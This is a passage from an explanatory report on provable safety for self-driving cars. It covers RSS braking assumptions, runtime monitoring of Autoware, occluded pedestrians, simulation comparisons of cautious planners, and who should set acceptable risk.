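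At the van, the interval shield allowed the car to drive on after three empty frames, when it calculated a belief of at most 0.7%. If fog cuts the detection rate to 30%, the correct belief is 1.9%. The shield's stated confidence does not cover the risk of such a drop in detection.

Worst-case planners also depend on the weather, because they need to know how far the car can see. The hill-crest formula of Nyberg and colleagues allows 21 metres per second when the car can see 50 metres, but only 11 when fog reduces that to 15 metres. If the planner still assumes 50 metres in that fog, its proof no longer guarantees safety.

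In Miao and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected car failed only in fog or rain. On real roads, the clearest evidence comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the American website Electrek, describes the investigation, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras while the system was on. The investigation is an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

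Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y cars. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked the company for everything connected to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". The agency thinks the document may show that Tesla knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras alone.

The nine crashes show that conditions in which an observation model fails occur in ordinary driving. They do not test a formal guarantee. They also cannot give a crash rate, because there is no figure for how far these cars drove in such conditions.

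### Friction, slopes and other drivers

Worst-case planners also assume limits on how hard vehicles brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined these limits in RSS. Intel, then the parent company of Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast.

Friction limits how hard a car can brake. On a flat road, the greatest deceleration is $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. On a downhill slope of angle $\theta$, it falls to

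$$g\,(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta),$$

because the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forward. With $\mu = 0.7$, a 10% slope reduces the limit from 6.9 to 5.9 metres per second squared. On ice with $\mu = 0.1$, the same slope reduces it to zero, and the car slides on without slowing.

Turning also uses up friction. A car taking a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 15 metres per second needs a lateral acceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared. On a flat road with $\mu = 0.7$, that leaves 5.2 metres per second squared for braking.

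Koopman and colleagues calculated the RSS gap for two cars at 25 metres per second (56 mph), with a response time of half a second. The table gives part of their results, in metres.

| Hardest braking by the front car | Rear car manages only 0.05g (ice) | Rear car manages 0.3g | Rear car manages 0.6g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 1g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| no limit | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

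The gap depends mostly on the rear car's own braking, which it can estimate only roughly. Hot brakes, worn tyres or a splash of water can weaken its braking without warning. The front car's limit is uncertain too, since most cars brake at no more than about 1g but those with better tyres or brakes can exceed it.

The original formula can also miss a collision partway through braking if the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. If the rear car brakes at 1g and the front car at only 0.3g, the original formula gives a safe gap of zero, while the corrected one gives 1.4 metres.

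Koopman and colleagues list real events that break the assumptions even when every number is right. A lead vehicle can slide backwards down an icy hill, or hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. A lorry can spill a load that makes the road slippery, as one carrying slime eels did. The vehicle ahead can also swerve to reveal a much slower one that is already too close.

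*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, defends such assumptions by arguing that no method can ensure future safety without assuming something about what other vehicles will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no accidents if everyone follows the rules, so the guarantee does not cover encounters with drivers who break them. Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, state that RSS can ensure safe driving only if perception is free of errors.

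Assumptions are unavoidable, but that doesn't settle which values to use. If a car keeps the 40.5-metre gap on ice, the theorem is still valid, but the gap was calculated from the wrong input for that road.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, such as "dry, flat motorway" and "ice on a hill", and proving safety separately in each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right region. They reject putting probability distributions directly into the RSS formulas because this would lose much of the benefit of a proof.

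The car would choose its region using Bayesian reasoning. In their example, the estimated risk of a child running into the road is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car switches to a very low speed. A school at drop-off time, as in Santa Monica, could have its own region. The proof within each region would be as strong as before, but the overall guarantee would again depend on a belief.

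### Checking the assumptions while driving

The strongest argument for proofs is that their assumptions are explicit, so software can check them on the road. RSS is well suited to such checks because its safety condition uses only current quantities, such as the gap and speeds.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) tests the idea on the controller of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The controller steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. Ishii first used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that, in a simplified model, the car stays within a narrow band around its route to the next target point, and that from there some sequence of accelerations always brings it to the target at the right speed.

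A monitor then checked whether the real controller met the model's conditions, including limits on acceleration and on how sharply the car turns. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo in two simulators and cut the recordings into more than 4,000 overlapping stretches, each ending near a target point. A stretch counted as a success if the car came within 0.2 metres of the target and within 0.8 metres per second of the target speed.

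| Result | Simple simulator | Simulator with detailed physics |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| A condition failed on the way, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed on the way, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The car reached its target in every stretch the monitor approved. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that suitable accelerations exist. When a condition failed on the way, the car missed its target more than 80% of the time, so few of these warnings were false alarms. But the proof didn't apply to between a sixth and a quarter of the stretches. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share in which all conditions held and the car reached its target fell to 64% and 44%.

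Ishii left out seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the other because planning or control had failed and produced no recordings. The monitor ran on recordings after the drives, although Ishii considers it fast enough to run during one. It did not test perception.

A monitor must also detect a fault and intervene before the safety margin runs out, despite delays in sensing, computing and braking (*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). At the van, the car has 0.75 seconds to stop. If a monitor adds 0.1 seconds to the existing 0.2-second delay, the safe speed drops from 2.75 to 2.25 metres per second.

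Engineers often have to use test data to set a monitor's thresholds, such as how unusual an image must be to raise an alarm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that this calibration does not turn a threshold into a formal guarantee.

The hardest assumption to check is that the detector hasn't missed anyone, because the car can only find out when it passes the van and sees the space behind it. If errors are independent between frames, about 1.8 of every 500 vans that produced three empty frames will turn out to have a pedestrian behind them. If errors repeat in every frame, about 10.5 will, so a few hundred vans are enough to distinguish the two cases. If the cars collected this data at normal speed, about two of those ten pedestrians would step out in front of them. Test cars that creep past every van could collect the same data before launch.

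## What a guarantee costs in speed and progress

Creeping past every parked van would protect hidden pedestrians but slow every trip. A useful guarantee therefore has to be a reach-avoid property with a deadline, not a safety property alone. Driving faster makes the deadline easier to meet but lengthens the car's stopping distance.

### The frozen robot

A planner that must rule out every possible collision sometimes finds no acceptable plan, so the robot stops and stays where it is even though there is a way through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. It arises in crowds because the set of positions each person could reach grows with time, and after a few seconds these sets together cover every route.

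Parked vehicles can freeze a car even when nobody is in view. In the van example, a pedestrian could be in the car's path 0.75 seconds after coming into view, so the car had to be able to stop within that time. If the path runs $w$ metres from the van and pedestrians move at up to $u$ metres per second, the highest safe speed is

$$v = b\left(\frac{w}{u} - \tau\right),$$

where $b$ is the braking and $\tau$ the delay. With braking of 7 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.3 seconds and pedestrians who move at up to 2 metres per second, a gap of 1.5 metres allows 3.15 metres per second (7 mph). At a gap of 0.6 metres, the limit falls to zero. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has only 0.55 metres on each side, so it could not move at all beside a row of parked vans.

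*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (Van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues, 2023) describes this weakness in a planner that forbids every place a hidden pedestrian could reach. The planner always has a safe next step, but enough hidden areas can block it completely. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) notes that a car may be unable to move forward until it has seen the whole hidden area, which it can often see only by moving forward. The shields that got stuck on the simulated taxiway failed in a similar way.

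Van der Ploeg and colleagues keep the car from freezing by treating hidden road users as a cost instead of a constraint. Their planner gives each place a risk value and looks for a path that combines low risk with progress. In one simulation, a car with a top speed of 5 metres per second (11 mph) drove past parked cars that hid a pedestrian. It cut its speed by 65% before it saw the pedestrian 6.5 metres ahead, then let him cross. When the planner ignored hidden road users, the car kept its speed, saw him 5 metres ahead and swerved past with 0.3 metres of clearance.

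This planner doesn't rule out any path, so it can always choose one, but it has no limit on the risk it accepts. The test was also easy, because it assumed pedestrians move no faster than 0.84 metres per second, well below normal walking speed.

### Safe speeds past a hidden child

The hill-crest formula gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within the distance it can see. The table applies it to a child who comes out from behind a parked vehicle into the car's lane, assuming the same braking and delay as above. The last column gives the time the car takes to drive down a 200-metre street lined with parked vehicles.

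| Distance at which the child becomes visible | Highest safe speed | Time for 200 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 4.7 m/s (11 mph) | 42 s |
| 5 m | 6.5 m/s (15 mph) | 31 s |
| 10 m | 9.9 m/s (22 mph) | 20 s |

At 25 mph, driving the same street takes 18 seconds. If the designer sets a deadline of 40 seconds and a child could appear 3 metres ahead anywhere along the street, no policy can satisfy the reach-avoid property, which requires the car to reach the end of the street by the deadline without hitting the child.

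The car in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph and would need 6.4 metres to stop from that speed under these assumptions. No published figure was found for the distance at which the girl came into view, so it is unclear which row of the table fits the crash.

We can compare driving at 17 mph with driving at 15 mph without knowing that distance. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and $17^2 - 15^2 = 8^2$, so braking from 17 to 8 mph takes as much road as braking from 15 mph to a stop. Waymo says its car had slowed to under 6 mph at contact. If so, a car with the same reaction time and brakes, travelling at 15 mph when she appeared at the same distance, would have stopped before reaching her. A school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per 100 metres.

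This calculation uses hindsight, because a planner has to choose its speed before it knows where a child will appear. With the table's braking and delay, if the girl had come out 4 metres ahead, a car travelling at 15 mph would have hit her at about 9 mph, and one travelling at 17 mph would have hit her at about 13 mph. Only a car travelling at less than 13 mph would have stopped in time.

### The price of caution in simulation

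*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserts hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic from Waymo's public dataset and controls when each one comes into view. For each encounter, it searches up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that avoids a collision. One group of tests contains only encounters where the search found no safe manoeuvre once the hazard was visible, but did find one for a car that had seen it earlier. A planner does well on these only if it slows down before it sees the hazard.

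The table gives each planner's collision rate and the median distance it covered in four seconds with the hazard removed. The first three planners use the same standard car-following rule.

| Planner | Pedestrians: collisions | Pedestrians: distance | Vehicles: collisions | Vehicles: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible traffic | 100% | 40.9 m | 100% | 62.7 m |
| Drives more slowly | 11.6% | 23.9 m | 11.1% | 36.7 m |
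| Allows for hidden road users | 23.7% | 17.1 m | 16.0% | 49.3 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 41.1 m | 69.4% | 60.8 m |
| LatentDriver (learned) | 73.9% | 45.6 m | 90.3% | 63.7 m |

The slower version covered about 40% less distance than the one that only reacted. In the pedestrian tests, the slower version had fewer collisions and went further than the version that allowed for hidden road users. In the vehicle tests, the version that allowed for hidden road users went further but had slightly more collisions, though with only 31 tests that difference in collisions could be due to chance.

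The collision rates probably make the slow planners look safer than they are. Some of the simulated pedestrians step out only when the car reaches a certain position and speed, which a slow car may never do. Ma and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the hazard appeared and the car avoided it without breaking other rules or arriving too late for the encounter. By that measure, the slower version succeeded in 6% of pedestrian tests, and the version that allowed for hidden road users succeeded in 10%.

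They also retrained LatentDriver on examples of safe manoeuvres and tested it on encounters that still allowed a safe reaction. Its collision rate was 24%, compared with 78% after retraining on ordinary driving alone, but it covered 58 metres in eight seconds instead of 71 metres. In the tests where it went at least as far as the other version, it still collided less often (42% against 77%), so slower driving explains only part of the improvement. Contacts with other road users rose from 0.4% to 4.6%. Some of these contacts may have happened because the recorded traffic could not react to the car.

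A planner can also recover speed by accepting a small, stated risk. Wang and colleagues simulated a crossing where a parked truck hid pedestrians who walked out at random times. Before the drive, they used simulation to estimate the probability of staying safe for the next 10 seconds from each position and speed. Their controller intervenes when that probability falls below a target of 90% or 95%. The table gives the share of 50 runs without a collision and the average travel time.

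| Controller | Start 180 m away | Start 120 m away | Start 60 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the risk within a ceiling | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Avoids every place a hidden pedestrian could reach | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |

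The controller with the risk ceiling took between a quarter and a half less time than the one that braked for any risk. The second is a crude version of worst-case planning, because it brakes equally hard whether the risk is tiny or large. In theory, the planner that avoids every reachable place should never collide, but it collided in up to 18% of runs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate model of how the car moves. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much a well-built worst-case planner would slow the car. The risk targets are also far too loose for a real street, and 50 runs without a collision would support only a claim that the collision rate is below about 6%.

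*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a test that penalises both recklessness and needless caution. It measures how often the car has slowed to 4.5 metres per second (10 mph) or less before a hidden pedestrian emerges, and how often it drives at least 1 metre per second slower than an expert in matched control scenes. A planner that always drove very slowly would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

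### Getting a better view

A car that sees further past an obstacle can go faster with the same guarantee. Suppose a child stands 1 metre beyond the van's front corner and half a metre in from its side, ready to step out. A sensor at the front of the car that passes $y$ metres from the van first sees the child from a distance of

$$1 + \frac{y}{0.5} \text{ metres},$$

measured along the road. At 1 metre from the van that is 3 metres, and at 2 metres it is 5. Moving one metre sideways therefore raises the safe speed from 11 to 15 mph. Reacting faster also helps. With a delay of 0.1 seconds instead of 0.3, the safe speed for a child 5 metres ahead rises from 15 to 17 mph.

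Gilhuly, Sadeghi and Smith (2024), in *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions*, built a planner that looks for such positions within the car's lane. It computes a map that scores each position by how much of the relevant hidden area the car could see from there. Earlier methods add a separate cost term for each parked car, so on a street with cars parked on both sides the terms oppose each other and the planner hardly shifts the car within its lane.

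Gilhuly and colleagues simulated streets with randomly parked cars. A separate safety controller slowed the car whenever a hidden pedestrian moving at up to 1.9 metres per second might reach its path. On the more cluttered streets, with a desired speed of 10 metres per second, their planner averaged 7.1 metres per second and the two earlier methods averaged 6.3 and 6.5. Even with the best view, the car averaged almost 30% below its desired speed. With a desired speed of 5 metres per second, their planner was only 0.1 metres per second faster, and on the less cluttered streets it was no faster. They do not report collision rates.

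A proof still holds when the vehicle moves sideways, as long as a separate check tests every plan against hidden road users. That check also has to cover oncoming traffic, which the simulation did not include.

Tracking the hidden area over time also preserves the proof, as long as the tracked set includes every place where somebody could be. If the car misses a pedestrian in plain view, it marks an occupied place as empty, and the proof fails. Nyberg and colleagues suggest also treating a margin around the edge of the visible area as hidden, but the guarantee would then hold only if the margin were large enough to cover the perception errors.

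Planning for future observations let their planner slow down before the hill crest. It also preserves the proof, because safety depends only on the exact check of the next stretch and its fallback. They therefore propose replacing the slow checks further ahead with a learned approximation. An error in that approximation could make the car brake late and hard, but the exact check would still prevent a collision as long as its assumptions held.

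Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, compute two paths at once, one that makes faster progress and a more cautious fallback. The paths are identical for the first half second, so the car can wait to see more before it commits to either. In a simulated junction with ten other vehicles, some of them out of view, the car crossed in 12.5 seconds. With two other planners, it took 16.4 and 17.9 seconds and almost stopped. The car did not collide with any of these three planners, but it did with a version that ignored hidden vehicles.

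The result comes from one simulated scene. The "real-world" test used one-tenth-scale robots, and a motion-capture system supplied their positions, so it did not test perception. The planner slows down as a risk score rises, but this does not rule out every collision with a hidden vehicle. Zheng and colleagues assume that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes and acknowledge that this limits the method's use around pedestrians.

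Other vehicles and roadside sensors could also tell the car what is behind the van. Ma and colleagues repeated each test run with the obstacles made transparent, which indicates how much perfect information might help. In the pedestrian tests, the collision rate fell from 100% to 7% for the rule that only reacts and from 84% to 54% for PDM-Closed. LatentDriver's rate did not change, probably because the software drops some visible objects before they reach the network.

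Wang and colleagues note that such communication cannot remove every occlusion. A report that somebody is behind the van can only make the car more cautious, but a report that nobody is there lets it speed up, so the proof then depends on the sender's sensors and on the message being genuine and recent. In 0.2 seconds, a pedestrian moving at 2 metres per second can walk 0.4 metres into an area that was empty when the message was sent.

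### Who decides which risks are reasonable

Better views reduce the conflict between safety and speed, but somebody still has to choose how much risk to accept. Wang and colleagues leave that choice to the system's designers. Accepting more risk saves the passengers time, but much of that risk falls on the child behind the van, who did not choose the trip.

American negligence law has a rule that resembles the expected-value planner's. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the harm's severity. With the van's costs, driving on would be negligent at the initial belief and reasonable after one empty frame. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but the rule reflects the idea that reasonable care has a limit.

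Too much caution can also cause injuries. Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, human drivers had 2.2 times its rate of injury crashes. If extra caution cut Waymo's rate by a tenth but made trips slower, injury crashes would still rise overall if riders moved more than about 8% of their miles back to human-driven cars.

The objection is that a total doesn't show who gets hurt. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published rules for automated driving. One rule allows such systems only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which concerns total harm. Another, for unavoidable crashes, forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. Van der Ploeg and colleagues cite a 2023 planner by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp that limits risk and distributes it across everyone in traffic. A designer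 could use the same idea to cap the risk to each pedestrian separately, so that no saving in passengers' time could justify exceeding the cap.

People also disagree about who should set the limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values in RSS, which would let the public debate them before a crash, though fixed values cannot suit every street. Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver is more flexible, but it gives engineers no number to build into a planner. In the United States, NHTSA is now judging after the fact whether Waymo's car was cautious enough in Santa Monica. The car was driving at 17 mph, a speed Waymo chose, since the speed limit there was higher.
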